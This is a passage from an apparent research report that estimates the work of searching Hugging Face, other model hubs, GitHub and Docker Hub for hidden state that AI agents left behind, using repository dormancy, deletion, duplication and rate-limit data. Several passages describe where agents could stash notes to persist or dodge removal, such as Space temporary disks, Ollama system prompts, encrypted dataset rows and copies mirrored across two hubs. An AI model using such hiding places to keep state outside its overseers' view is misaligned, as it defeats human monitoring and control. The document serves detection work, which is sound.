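Download counts show whether people use a finished model. It is harder to tell whether an unused model has been abandoned, because unanswered questions can be a sign of abandonment, but the owner of an unused model may not get any questions.

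### What each signal can show

The date of the last commit is the easiest signal to collect, but it can mislead because correcting one word in the model card resets it.

Commit counts can also mislead. Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023) collected data on more than 380,000 models on 6 November 2023 for *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*. One repository, CivitAI_model_info, had 97,237 commits. The researchers attribute most such extreme counts to programs that save automatically, for example after every training step. An agent that saved its notes every hour would add 720 commits a month, and its repository would look like a training run by commit count alone.

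In the same data, the median number of authors per model is one, so upkeep usually depends on a single person. A searcher can check whether that person's account has changed other repositories recently, but an active owner may still have abandoned this one. The owner may also be working elsewhere, so a repository with no recent commits on the hub can belong to an active project. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) compared commits on the hub with commits to the same models' source code on GitHub and found that activity in the two places matched to varying degrees.

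Unanswered discussions can be good evidence of abandonment, but few models have any discussions. In *On the Suitability of Hugging Face Hub for Empirical Studies*, Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot examined all 636,072 repositories that were public in October 2023, including datasets and Spaces. Only 29,898 of the 381,240 models (7.8%) had a discussion or pull request, so the other roughly 351,000 can't be judged this way.

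An owner can declare a version finished by giving it a tag such as "v1.0", but few do. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) studied about 1,200 tagged releases from a set of more than 50,000 models, so at most about 2.4% of those models had a tagged release.

Continuing downloads are the best sign that a model with no recent commits is still in use, though the download counter has limits. *Lessons Learned from Mining the Hugging Face Repository* (Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and Franch, 2024) points out that the hub doesn't preserve past download counts. The hub does preserve commits, so a single crawl is enough to reconstruct years of changes to a model, but not its past usage.

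### How soon activity stops

Most models are complete within a day. In the November 2023 data, the median model has three commits, and 71% of models have fewer than five. The median time between commits is 27 minutes, so a model with three commits at that interval is finished in under an hour. The mean is 52.6 days because some owners return after months.

There seems to be no published figure for the share of repositories with a single commit, and such a figure would be easy to misinterpret. Hugging Face normally adds the .gitattributes file in its own first commit, so a model uploaded in one go has two commits, and a repository with only one commit is usually one that nobody ever filled. Ait and colleagues found that 67,341 repositories, or 10.6% of the total, contained only .gitattributes, which is probably close to the single-commit share. Their count misses empty repositories that have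 a default README.

The duration of activity was measured for the 252,152 repositories that were at least six months old. "Activity" includes discussions and pull requests as well as commits, so a comment from someone unconnected to the repository counts.

| Time over which a repository was active | Share of the 252,152 |
|---|---|
| One month or less | 85.65% |
| More than six months | 4.94% |
| More than a year | 2.33% |

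The last share is too low because many of these repositories were less than a year old and couldn't have been active for longer. It amounts to about 5,900 repositories, and the hub already had 74,970 models in October 2022, so the share among repositories old enough to qualify was at most about 8%.

Another passage in the paper needs correcting. As worded, half of all repositories had seen no activity for four months, and more than 60% had seen none for ten. That is impossible, because about 60% of the repositories were less than six months old. The accompanying chart is cumulative and shows how many repositories had their last activity within a given number of months. Read that way, half had been active in the past four months and just over 60% in the past ten, which leaves a little under 40% silent for longer. (A separate figure of 37.4% for repositories with no activity after their first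 month probably uses a total that includes the younger ones.)

The dormant share depends heavily on how many new repositories the hub has, so the 2023 figure can't simply be carried over. In the crawl that Wu and colleagues made in February 2026, 1,935,844 models were about six months old or more. If 85.65% of them stopped changing within a month, then

1,935,844 × 0.8565 ≈ 1,660,000

models had been dormant for roughly six months or longer, or 62% of all public models. This assumes that models in 2026 behave like repositories of all kinds in 2023. Some of the remaining old models had surely gone quiet too, so the real share is probably higher.

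A heavily used repository can still go a long time without activity. Judging by another chart from Ait and colleagues, at least one of the 100 most-downloaded repositories had been inactive for about two and a half years. All of the 100 most-liked ones had been active within the past ten months or so, perhaps because people who like a model also discuss it.

### What "low maintenance" means

The November 2023 study also sorted models by how well their owners maintain them. Castaño and colleagues used k-means clustering, which divides items into a chosen number of groups by similarity. They chose two groups and compared models on six features.

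| Average for the group | High maintenance | Low maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 62,818 (16.4%) | 319,477 (83.6%) |
| Commits | 28.7 | 3.0 |
| Commits per month | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Longest period without a commit | 171 days | 256 days |
| Authors | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Discussions closed | 17.3% | 0.1% |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the two percentages for the number of models.)

The 83.6% figure is not a reliable measure of how many models are neglected. The method always splits models into two groups, and the low group includes models that their owners finished in an hour as well as models they gave up on. Reinforcement-learning models, many of them course exercises, make up 17.8% of the low group and 1.4% of the high group.

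Popularity also affects the result directly, because an owner can close discussions only if somebody opens them. The high group averages 11,390 downloads per model and the low group 241, but this difference doesn't show that maintenance attracts users.

Even in the high group, the longest period without a commit averages almost six months. This measure probably includes the time since the last commit, because the low group averages three commits 61 days apart, or about 122 days from first to last, and a gap of 256 days would hardly fit within that span. If so, the measure partly reflects a model's age. Either way, a six-month cutoff will label many models dormant that their owners still maintain.

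### Turnover among popular models

Popular models are replaced much faster than popular software packages, but this is a change of rank and not of upkeep. Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, compared the 1,000 most-downloaded models on four dates between June 2022 and April 2024. About half the list changed each time. In total, 2,535 different models appeared on it, compared with 1,127 packages on the equivalent lists for npm, the main registry of JavaScript software. The three later lists therefore added an average of

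(2,535 − 1,000) ÷ 3 ≈ 512 new models each,

against about 42 new packages for npm.

Some of the early turnover may come from gaps in the data. The first list draws on a collection of only 10,406 models, and the second on a collection of 15,913 from five different hubs. If a collection omitted a popular model, that model would appear to have dropped off the list. Such gaps could explain why many models left the list and came back later. But the last two lists draw on much fuller data, and about half the models also changed between those.

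Different publishing habits explain part of the contrast. Developers release each new version of an npm package under the same name, so the name can stay on the list for years. A new version of a model often gets a new repository and users move to it, so the old model drops down the ranking even if its owner still answers every question about it.

### Estimating how many models disappear

A deleted repository vanishes from the public list along with its history, so an outsider can count deletions only by comparing the list at two dates. The mid-2026 snapshot from Erfan and colleagues has 2,942,466 models, of which 632,358 date from 2026 and 2,310,108 are older. Hugging Face's January count was 2.43 million, so about 120,000 models, or 5%, seem to have disappeared since then.

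This is probably too high, because the January count has no exact date. Bajcsy and Keyrouz counted 2,305,649 models on 22 December 2025, and *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) gives 2,556,240 for 3 February. The hub therefore gained about 5,830 models a day between those dates. At a steady pace it would have reached 2.43 million around 12 January, and the January count would include some 66,000 models from the new year. The total at the start of the year would then be

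2,305,649 + 10 × 5,830 ≈ 2,364,000,

which leaves about 54,000 missing models, or 2.3%. Growth may have been uneven over the holidays, so a range of 2 to 5% seems fair.

The same snapshot allows similar estimates for older models. Liang and colleagues report totals for October 2022 and March 2023. Interpolating between them gives about 111,000 models at the end of 2022 if the hub grew by a steady percentage, and 117,000 if it grew by a steady number of models. The total for the end of 2024 can be estimated from González and colleagues' March 2025 count by subtracting the average daily additions for each day since January. That row gives a range because the exact date of the March count is unknown.

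| Models public at the end of | Estimated number then | Of that age in mid-2026 | Missing | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 111,000 to 117,000 | 100,576 | 9 to 14% | About 3½ years |
| 2024 | 1.25 to 1.35 million | 1,164,303 | 7 to 14% | About 1½ years |
| 2025 | 2.36 to 2.43 million | 2,310,108 | 2 to 5% | About half a year |

A similar share of models is missing from 2022 and from 2024, even though the 2022 models have had two more years to disappear. Owners may mostly delete models while they are new, or people who joined the hub later may delete more. The ranges are too wide to tell.

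All three rows assume that the sources count the same public list and that creation dates are correct. "Missing" includes models whose owners made them private and models that Hugging Face removed. A model that was private in 2025 and became public in 2026 offsets one that disappeared, so the true losses are larger than these net figures.

Direct observations are scarce. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports a manual check of 379 language models, three of which (0.8%) couldn't be opened. The paper suggests that their owners had deleted or renamed them. Two of the three belonged to the same account and had consecutive numbers in their names. Calculating a rate of deletion or renaming would require knowing how much time passed between listing the models and checking them.

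When a model is renamed, comparing lists by identifier makes it look as if one model was deleted and another added. Matching the hashes of the large files would catch most renames. A searcher who saved the earlier file tree can also see the names and sizes of the files in a deleted repository, but can't recover the files themselves.

### Account names that become free

If an owner deletes or renames an account, and the hub lets someone else register the old name, the new holder can create a repository with the old identifier. Software that requests the model by name may then load the new holder's files.

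A searcher who compares only repository names would mistake such a repository for a dormant one that its owner had revived. The commit history would show the difference, because the old commits would be missing. A searcher who saves the creation date and the first commit's identifier with each name can automate this check.

An agent that remembers only a name faces the same risk. After the account disappears, the agent could find nothing under that name, or could find files that a stranger put there.

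### When a dormant repository changes

So few old models change that a searcher could list all the changes. Casey and colleagues found 1,034 old repositories that had changed in 2024, up to August, or roughly 1.4% of the number of models on the hub in October 2022. The true share may be somewhat higher, because they included only repositories with a model file and some old ones no longer exist. If 1.4% of the 555,755 models from March 2024 changed over a similar period, a searcher would have about 7,800 to look at.

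Most of these changes probably have ordinary explanations. Two of the most common commit authors in the 2023 data are automated accounts, SFconvertbot and librarian-bot. A typical commit message in that data describes adding a copy of the weights in safetensors format. Such a commit can add a new file of several gigabytes to a repository that had been unchanged for years. If it was submitted as a pull request, somebody with write access had to accept it, which suggests that the owner, or whoever now controls the account, is still active.

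The files that changed are more informative than the date. Casey and colleagues extracted 17,773 commits from 1,032 of these old repositories, and 4,889 of them (27.5%), including the original uploads, added or altered a file with a model extension. The 2023 maintenance study found that the main weights file makes up a falling share of edits as a model develops, so late changes to weights are probably less common than 27.5% suggests. A program should first check whether a new weights file holds the same numbers as the old one in a different format. The repository is worth opening if the numbers differ or if someone has added a page of text that isn't a model card.

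A late change may not be the owner's, because a stranger with a stolen password or access key can commit under the owner's name. A repository with no changes may still get visits, since reading a file leaves no commit.

Restricting a search to dormant repositories gains little. If all hidden agent state were in the 62% of models that had been inactive for six months, discarding the rest would make each repository searched about 1.6 times as likely to contain some. The restriction would also exclude recent uploads. Files that agents left on the hub in July 2026 can't count as dormant under a six-month test until January 2027.

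## Repeating the measurements on datasets, Spaces and other hubs

In August 2026, Hugging Face had about a million datasets and 1.44 million Spaces. A search limited to models would miss these, which made up 45% of the hub's public repositories and included the kinds of repository that OpenAI's agents used in July.

### How many datasets and Spaces there are

Published totals for datasets in 2026 range from 500,000 to 1.5 million. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, which presumably draws on Hugging Face's August report, reports that datasets grew from 711,000 in January to one million, and Spaces from one million to 1.44 million over the same period. Hugging Face's documentation gives 1.5 million of each. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned 500,000 datasets and one million applications when the company announced in September that it was buying the hub, according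 to The Korea Times' *Nvidia to spend $13 bil. on Hugging Face* (2026).

Huang's numbers are probably just old. Reynolds gives "over 500,000" datasets for 2025 in Hugging Face's spring report, and Spaces totalled one million in January. The documentation is inconsistent, because the figure further down the same page is "over 500k public datasets".

| Date | Datasets | Spaces |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 65,761 | 156,642 |
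| April 2024 | 136,906 | Not given |
| 2025 | Over 500,000 | Not given |
| January 2026 | 711,000 | 1 million |
| 12 May 2026 | 1 million | Not given |
| August 2026 | 1 million | 1.44 million |
| November 2026 | 1 million | 1.5 million |

The 2023 row comes from Osborne and colleagues, and the April 2024 figure comes from the counter on Hugging Face's dataset page. AI World's *Hugging Face reaches 1 million datasets on their platform* (2026) gives the May date. The November totals come from Hugging Face's autumn report, as given in IT之家's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (2026).

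The total of one million datasets is oddly low. Between January and 12 May the number rose by at least 2,200 a day, and at that rate it would have reached about 1.4 million by the end of November. The autumn report's other figures allow a similar total. The hub gained about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of the year. Roughly 760,000 of these were models, judging by the count of 3,192,960 models that Hugging Face showed in late October, and about 500,000 were Spaces. That leaves up to 740,000 new datasets, which would bring the total to 1.45 million. The true number is lower if the 2 million include repositories that owners have since deleted.

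So "one million" in November may only mean "more than a million", and the documentation's 1.5 million may be more accurate than it seems. For August, one million is the better figure, because theCUBE Research gives the other two totals to the nearest 10,000 and probably didn't round this one much more coarsely. Reading the hub's list of datasets would settle the question, and it takes at most about 1,500 requests.

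The number of datasets also grew faster, about fifteenfold from October 2023 to August 2026, compared with about ninefold for Spaces and for models. The hub had one dataset for every five models at the start of that period and one for every three at the end.

### Use and documentation of datasets

The broadest comparison of the three kinds of repository is still the one from October 2023.

| Share of repositories with | Models | Datasets | Spaces |
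|---|---|---|---|
| No downloads | 71% | 70% | Not applicable |
| No likes | 91% | 88% | Not given |
| No discussions | 84% | 91% | 96% |
| No licence | 65% | 72% | Not given |

By these measures, people neglect datasets about as much as models. If the 70% share still held in August 2026, about 700,000 datasets had no recent downloads. Zero downloads is stronger evidence of disuse for a dataset than for a model, because a request for any file in a dataset counts as a download.

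Most repositories of all three kinds have at most one contributor. One Space had 282 people contributing commits, while the most for any model was 18.

A newer measurement would be easy to make with Hugging Face's *dataset cards with metadata*, a public table that lists the text of dataset cards along with their owners, likes and what appear to be download counts. One row describes a cleaned-up copy of Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers for training chatbots, with 5.2 million downloads and 35 likes. That is about 150,000 downloads per like, so most of the downloads presumably come from programs.

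The same table contains an innocent near-duplicate of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models. A searcher who compared the copy, which is about 4 MB, with the original would find a large part missing. Whoever made the copy left that part out because it took too long to process on every load.

Much of the recent growth comes from robotics. IT之家 reports that the number of robotics datasets rose fifteenfold in a year, as thousands of people uploaded recordings from their own robots. The two most popular had more than 900,000 downloads each in 30 days. Those counts may be inflated, since the hub combines one address's requests only within five minutes. Somebody who spends a whole day downloading a very large dataset could add up to

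24 × 12 = 288 downloads.

These recordings matter to a searcher because they are long, machine-produced logs, often uploaded by one person with little explanation, and an agent's log of its own actions could look much the same from the outside. Their contents are easier to check than a model's, though. The hub's Data Studio displays many datasets in a browser, and software can read a few rows without downloading the rest. Encrypted rows would look like gibberish, but so would some kinds of compressed sensor data.

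Licence figures for datasets need the same care as those for models. Jewitt and colleagues cite an earlier study for the claim that 53.5% of Hugging Face datasets carry the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, both of which allow almost any use. In October 2023 these two licences covered 43% of the datasets that had a licence, or about 12% of all datasets. The 53.5% figure probably excludes datasets without a licence.

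Jewitt and colleagues checked 1,015 permissively licensed datasets, all connected to working applications, and found that 96.5% lacked the full licence text. A missing licence file is therefore normal even for datasets that people rely on, and is not a reason to inspect a dataset for hidden agent state.

### Spaces that no longer run

A Space can stop working without any change to its repository, for example because a library it depends on has changed, a model it uses has been deleted or an access key has expired. Hugging Face labels each Space with a status such as "Running", "Sleeping" or "Runtime error". One user's page lists two Spaces made from the same template on the same day in November 2025, one running and the other showing an error.

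The total of 1.44 million almost certainly includes Spaces in all these states, so it overstates the number of working apps. Counting the labels would give only a rough idea of how many are broken. A sleeping app is one that the hub has switched off to save computing power, and it may start normally or fail when the next visitor arrives. Someone would have to wake it to find out, but waking several hundred thousand apps would use a lot of Hugging Face's hardware, and the company might well object. An app marked as running can also open normally and then fail when a visitor presses a button.

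Whether a Space is labelled broken or working matters less to a search than its files, because the code is equally readable in both and an agent could fetch notes from either. A bigger problem is that a running Space can write files to a temporary disk outside its repository, where a census of the repository would miss them. These files normally disappear when the app restarts, unless the owner has attached permanent storage.

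A Space could hold an agent's notes and run the code that uses them, whereas a dataset can only store the notes for another computer to read. The Space needs no model weights if its code calls a model hosted elsewhere. Copying a Space takes one click, so many Spaces will contain nearly the same code, and a searcher could save time by comparing each copy with its original.

### Other model hubs

Nearly all the measurements described so far are of Hugging Face. One exception, the five-hub collection that Jones and colleagues used, is small and old. The Hugging Face percentages don't necessarily apply to other hubs, because they hold different material and organise it differently.

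| Hub | What it mainly holds | What one entry can contain |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope, from Alibaba | Models of all kinds, datasets and apps | One repository, much as on Hugging Face |
| Civitai | Image-generation models and many adapters for them | Several versions of a model |
| Kaggle Models, from Google | Models for use in Kaggle's notebooks and competitions | Several variations of a model, each with its own versions |
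| Ollama | Language models packaged to run on a user's own computer | Several sizes and levels of precision |

An entry on Kaggle or Ollama can therefore correspond to ten or twenty repositories on Hugging Face. A hub with fewer entries doesn't necessarily have fewer models, and its share of unused entries may be low only because popular and unpopular versions share a page.

A hub's usual contents also affect what would look suspicious there. Almost every entry on Civitai holds weights, so a text-only entry would be unusual, while Hugging Face has a great many of them. But adapters are common on Civitai, so someone could hide one among many others.

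Ollama stores a model as separate pieces, each with its own SHA-256 fingerprint. One piece holds the weights, and others can hold a licence, settings or a system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before every conversation). Somebody could put an agent's notes in the system prompt of a popular model without changing its weights. As on Hugging Face, a searcher who recognises the weights should still read the small pieces stored with them.

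### Copies that survive deletion

A mirror is a copy of a repository on another site. Suppose one person publishes a model on Hugging Face and another uploads the same files to ModelScope. If the owner later deletes the original, the copy remains, because the two hubs have separate storage and accounts. Neither the owner nor Hugging Face can remove the copy without ModelScope's help.

A searcher can sometimes recover deleted files from a mirror on another hub. A file tree saved before the deletion contains the files' fingerprints, so the searcher can look for files with the same fingerprints on other hubs and download them there. This fails if whoever made the mirror converted the weights to another format.

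People who mirror a repository on another hub tend to copy the current files and leave behind the older commits, other branches and pull requests. The mirror also has its own creation date and a download count that starts at zero. A model that has been popular for years can therefore look new and unused on the second hub, and notes that its owner deleted in an earlier commit will probably be missing from the mirror.

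Some sites called mirrors don't keep a complete copy of Hugging Face. They forward requests to it and may temporarily save recently requested files. Such a site can keep supplying a file for days after it is deleted from Hugging Face and then lose it, so a searcher who finds a missing file there should download it immediately.

Someone hiding agent state could put copies on two hubs so that it survives if one hub removes it. The agent would then have to remember two addresses. Anyone trying to remove the files would have to report them to two companies, possibly in different countries, and check for a third copy.

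Copies are also the main reason why totals from different hubs can't be added. If one hub has 100,000 models, another has 40,000, and 30,000 are on both, the number of different models is

100,000 + 40,000 − 30,000 = 110,000.

The answer lies between 100,000 and 140,000, depending on the overlap. The overlap is hard to measure by name because people rename models when they copy them. Comparing fingerprints works better but misses converted files.

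Downloads from ModelScope and Hugging Face can in principle be added together, since each download is a separate event. But the sum is meaningful only if both hubs count the same kinds of request over the same period, and Alibaba's and Hugging Face's totals for Qwen apparently don't meet that condition.

### GitHub and Docker Hub

Researchers have studied sites that host ordinary software for longer than they have studied model hubs. GitHub, the largest site for source code, had over 5 million AI-related projects in late 2025, up from one million in 2020, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, which cites Stanford's AI Index. Hugging Face had about half as many models at the time.

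GitHub is a poor place to hide weights because it rejects ordinary files larger than 100 MB. Code, notes and an 84 MB adapter would fit, but a 16 GB model would have to go in GitHub's separate store for large files or be split into more than 160 pieces. *The Promises and Perils of Mining GitHub* (Kalliamvakou, Gousios and colleagues, 2014) found that most projects were personal and inactive, and that some people used the site as free storage.

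Duplication is far more common on GitHub than among model files. *DéjàVu* (Lopes, Maj and colleagues, 2017) examined 4.5 million projects in four programming languages, excluding forks, which GitHub labels as copies. About 70% of the code was copies of files that already existed elsewhere. The share was highest for JavaScript, where only 6% of files were distinct, largely because programmers upload the libraries they use along with their own code.

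Docker Hub hosts container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, including much of an operating system. Zhao, Tarasov and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Analysis of the Docker Hub Dataset*, downloaded 47 TB of compressed images and found that only about 3% of the files were unique. Two images made independently can share thousands of files if they are built on the same version of Linux.

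| Host | Sample | Share of files that are copies |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | All public models, March 2025, mostly large files | 20.8% |
| GitHub | 4.5 million projects, 2017 | About 70% |
| Docker Hub | 47 TB of images, 2019 | About 97% |

The order of the hosts is probably right, but the sizes of the gaps between them are not reliable. The Hugging Face count leaves out most small files, which are the ones people copy most on GitHub and Docker Hub. The figures for those two sites are also years old, and both sites have grown a great deal since.

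Unused material is common on Docker Hub too. In 2020 Docker announced that about 10 of the 15 PB stored on the site had gone unused for more than six months. This is a share of storage, so it can't be compared directly with the share of little-used models on Hugging Face. Neither figure can be compared directly with GitHub's inactive projects, where "inactive" refers to the owner's changes, not to visits.

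Hugging Face differs most clearly from GitHub in its documentation. Jewitt and colleagues checked repositories on both for the full licence text and a copyright notice. Of the GitHub applications they checked, 74.2% had both, compared with 3.2% of Hugging Face models and 2.3% of datasets. The applications all had at least one star, GitHub's version of a like, so a random sample would probably do worse, and the paper cites a study in which 34% of GitHub repositories had no licence file. But the choice of sample can't explain such a wide gap. Hugging Face users name the licence in the metadata without adding the licence file that GitHub users include.

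### What to expect on an unmeasured hub

Someone searching an unmeasured hub can reasonably expect most of it to be little used and rarely changed. On Hugging Face and GitHub, most repositories have a single owner, who soon stops changing them. On Hugging Face and Docker Hub, most of the material gets little or no use. All three hold many exact copies, although they serve different people and store different kinds of file. These patterns probably come from free uploads and storage, which give owners little reason to tidy up. The patterns may therefore be weaker on a hub that charges for space or reviews submissions.

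Searchers have to measure the size of each effect again on every hub. If 97% of files are copies, as on Docker Hub, removing files with known fingerprints leaves few to read. If 20.8% are copies, as measured for large model files, it leaves about four in five. Small samples miss most duplicates, so a searcher needs the fingerprints for the whole hub to know how much work they will save.

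## Estimating the work of a search

A search for hidden agent state starts with about three million models and has to narrow them to few enough for people to read. Wu and colleagues published how many models remained after each filter they applied to their February 2026 crawl, and those counts are the best available basis for estimating the work. Because they were looking for popular models, a searcher would have to drop some of their filters and reverse another.

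### From the full list to a shortlist

| Filter | Models left | Models removed | Use in a search for hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,669,509 | – | – |
| No repeated identifiers | 2,669,500 | 9 | Keep the filter |
| Older than 180 days | 1,935,844 | 733,656 | Drop it |
| At least 300 MiB | 967,002 | 968,842 | Keep it only when looking for full weights |
| Two or more likes | 66,909 | 900,093 | Reverse it |
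| Not broken, gated or private | 66,909 | 0 | Count these models separately |

Wu and colleagues left out recent models because the models' download and like counts hadn't had time to stabilize. A searcher needs those models, since the same rule applied to a crawl from August 2026 would remove everything that agents uploaded in July.

The size filter suits a search for full weights, but it discards most adapters and nearly every repository that holds only code and notes. Adapters, code or notes could be in any of the 968,842 models below the limit. Notes stored with a large set of weights would pass the filter.

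The filter for likes removes the models that a searcher most wants to see. Reversing it keeps the large, older models with no likes or only one:

967,002 − 66,909 = 900,093 models.

This barely narrows the search, because 93% of the large, older models have fewer than two likes. If recent models resemble older ones in size and likes, including them adds about 340,000 and brings the total to 1.24 million. The real total is probably somewhat higher, because new models have had less time to collect likes.

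Oddly, the last filter removed nothing. *Models Are Codes* (2024), a study of malicious code on Hugging Face, listed 760,999 models in July 2024 and excluded 55,008 of them (7.2%) because access was restricted. Perhaps Wu and colleagues' program couldn't read the file sizes of gated models, so the size filter had already removed them. If the share was still 7.2% in August 2026, the hub had about 214,000 restricted models then.

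*Models Are Codes* also found that 133,058 of the 705,991 models it could read (18.8%) contained only .gitattributes and a README. This count is the hub-wide result missing from the first row of the earlier table of tests for empty repositories. If the share still held in August 2026, about 560,000 models would have only a card and any older versions to inspect.

### Why the shares can't be multiplied

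The published shares suggest a shortcut. On Hugging Face, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, 32.7% have no card, 33.2% contain a duplicate file and an estimated 62% are dormant. Multiplying the four gives

0.856 × 0.327 × 0.332 × 0.62 ≈ 0.058,

or about 170,000 of the 2.96 million models. This would be right only if the four properties were independent, so that a model without a card was no more likely than any other to be little used.

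Out of every 100 models, about 86 are little used and 33 have no card. Since 86 + 33 is 19 more than 100, at least 19 models must be both, and at most 33 can be. Multiplying the two shares gives 28, but any number from 19 to 33 is possible. The number of models with all four properties could be anywhere from zero to about 968,000.

Two small samples suggest that missing cards are concentrated among models that hardly anyone downloads. Bajcsy and Keyrouz sorted the models by downloads and took every 100,000th one, and 8 of these 24 had no card. They also took 20 models from each of five download ranges between 1 and 100,000, and only 8 of these 100 had no card. The second sample includes far more well-used models than a random one would.

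The four shares also come from different years and cover different sets of models. A searcher should instead record all four properties for every model in one snapshot and count the models that have them all. With one row per model, an ordinary laptop can do the count in seconds.

### What each stage costs

Hugging Face limits how many requests a user can send in five minutes. It counts API requests, file downloads and web pages separately, according to its *Hub Rate limits*.

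| Account | API requests | File downloads | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No login, per internet address | 500 | 3,000 | 100 |
| Free | 1,000 | 5,000 | 200 |
| PRO | 2,500 | 12,000 | 400 |
| Team | 3,000 | 20,000 | 400 |
| Enterprise | 6,000 | 50,000 | 600 |
| Enterprise Plus | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Enterprise Plus with higher limits switched on | 100,000 | 500,000 | 10,000 |

These limits date from September 2025, and Hugging Face still applied them in late August 2026. By then it had raised the limits for its academic plan to the Team level. Each member of an organisation gets the full allowance, so ten colleagues can work ten times as fast as one. Hugging Face can also waive the limits, as it did in August 2026 for Ai2.

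The next table shows the limits applied to the hub as it was in August 2026, assuming that the searcher's program sends requests as fast as the account allows.

| Stage | Requests | Free account | Enterprise Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of models | 2,960 | 15 minutes | A few minutes |
| File trees of the main branches | 2.96 million | 10 days | 1 day |
| Model cards | About 2 million | 33 hours | Under 2 hours |
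| Lists of branches and commits | At least 5.9 million | 21 days | 2 days |
| File trees of datasets and Spaces | 2.44 million | 8½ days | 20 hours |

All five stages together take about six weeks with a free account and four days with one Enterprise Plus account. These figures exclude the file trees of older versions, because nobody can estimate the time for those without knowing how many versions there are. Protect AI's scans, described below, covered an average of 3.2 versions per repository, but that average counts only the versions the company scanned.

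For the model cards there is a measured time. Bajcsy and Keyrouz needed 17.87 days to download 1,576,166 README files, sending one request at a time. They put this at 0.49 seconds per request, but their own totals give

17.87 × 86,400 seconds ÷ 1,576,166 ≈ 0.98 seconds per file,

which is twice as long. Models without a card don't explain the difference, because spreading the time over all 2,305,649 models still gives 0.67 seconds each. The program may have sent both a HEAD and a GET request for each file. Or somebody may have made a mistake. Either way, a planner should use 0.98 seconds, which comes to about 23 days for the cards of August 2026.

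At that speed, a program downloads about 306 files in five minutes, or 6% of what a free account allows. The delay came from waiting for each file before requesting the next, and a program that requests 20 files at once would avoid most of it.

The choice of web address could matter even more. Only addresses that contain "/resolve/" get the generous limit for file downloads. Wu and colleagues fetched the cards from "/raw/" addresses, which may count as web pages. At a free account's limit of 200 pages every five minutes, fetching two million cards would take 35 days.

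The file trees include file hashes, so collecting them takes no extra work. At the March 2025 average of 3.7 large files per model, there would be about 11 million hashes to compare. At 64 bytes each, they would take up 0.7 GB of memory.

Searching full contents takes far more work. The models of August 2026 total an estimated 32 PB, which would take about 300 days to download at 10 gigabits per second. Skipping exact duplicates reduces that by only about 8%. In the early version of their storage study, Wang and colleagues give the usual speed of content-defined chunking as 50 to 100 MB per second, so a single process would take 10 to 20 years to chunk 32 PB.

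Comparing a single tensor per model takes far less time. Fetching 34 MB from each of the 900,093 large, older models with few likes transfers about 31 TB, which takes 7 hours on the same connection.

### Reading the text with a language model

Someone also has to read the text that these stages collect. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MalTotal*, measured what it costs to have a language model read code. They looked for malicious code in software repositories, using the model DeepSeek-V3 at $0.27 per million tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

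In a pilot test, the model received known malicious repositories in three forms: the complete code, the files that contained sensitive operations, and a short excerpt chosen by a person. With the complete code, a quarter of the repositories were too long for the model to read, and it missed 4.1% of the rest. With the excerpts, it could read every repository and missed 0.5%. Using the complete code would cost over $26,000 per million repositories, compared with $625 for the excerpts.

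The second estimate proved too low. Zhao and colleagues built a program to pick out the excerpts. Running it on 120,000 GitHub repositories cost $338, or about $2,800 per million repositories. At that rate, scanning 2.96 million would cost about $8,300.

Model cards are much shorter than programs. The cards that Bajcsy and Keyrouz processed come to 4.92 GB. At roughly 4 bytes per token, that is 1.23 billion tokens, and reading them costs

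1,230 × $0.27 ≈ $330,

plus a smaller or larger sum for the model's answers, depending on their length. A page of notes costs about a fiftieth of a cent. Money is therefore no great obstacle to reading every card on the hub, or every short text file once a program has fetched it.

Excerpts wouldn't work as well for finding an agent's notes. Zhao and colleagues' program finds the relevant code by looking for operations such as opening a network connection or deleting a file, because nearly all malicious code needs some of these. Notes contain no such operations, so the model would have to read the whole text and judge its purpose.

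### False alarms

Suppose that 10 of the 2.96 million models contain hidden agent state. Nobody knows the real number, and it may be zero. Suppose also that a program flags all 10, but wrongly flags 1% of the innocent models. The number of false alarms is then

2,959,990 × 0.01 ≈ 29,600.

A test that correctly clears 99% of models without hidden agent state still flags 29,610 models. Only 10 of them, or one in 2,961, contain hidden state.

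The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

(T × s) ÷ (T × s + (N − T) × f),

where N is the number of models, T is the number with hidden state, s is the share of those that the test catches, and f is the share of innocent models that it flags. When T is tiny compared with N, the result depends almost entirely on f.

| Innocent models flagged | False alarms | Real cases among the alarms |
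|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 29,600 | 1 in 2,961 |
| 1 in 240 | 12,300 | About 1 in 1,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 296 | About 1 in 31 |
| 1 in 296,000 | 10 | 1 in 2 |

The second row uses the error rate of a real scan. Zhao and colleagues' program raised 1,553 alerts on the 120,000 GitHub repositories. Of those alerts, 502 were false, or about one for every 240 repositories. Nobody has measured how well an AI model does when looking for agent notes, so its error rate could be higher or lower.

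People then have to check the alarms. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), a study of monitoring model files as they run, reports that an experienced analyst needs between 10 minutes and 3 hours to check one unfamiliar action. If checking a flagged repository takes as long, 29,600 false alarms would take one person 4,900 to 88,800 hours, or roughly 3 to 50 working years, and 296 would take 1 to 22 weeks.

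A second test that also wrongly flags 1% of innocent models would take a searcher from the first row to the third if the two tests' errors were independent, because both tests would then flag only 1 in 10,000 innocent models. But the errors overlap, as the properties of neglected models do. For example, any test for agent notes would probably flag a record of an agent run that somebody published for research.

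Narrowing the search first also reduces false alarms, but only in proportion to the number of models excluded. A 1% error rate on the 900,093 large models with few likes would still produce about 9,000 false alarms.

### What hub-wide malware scans have found

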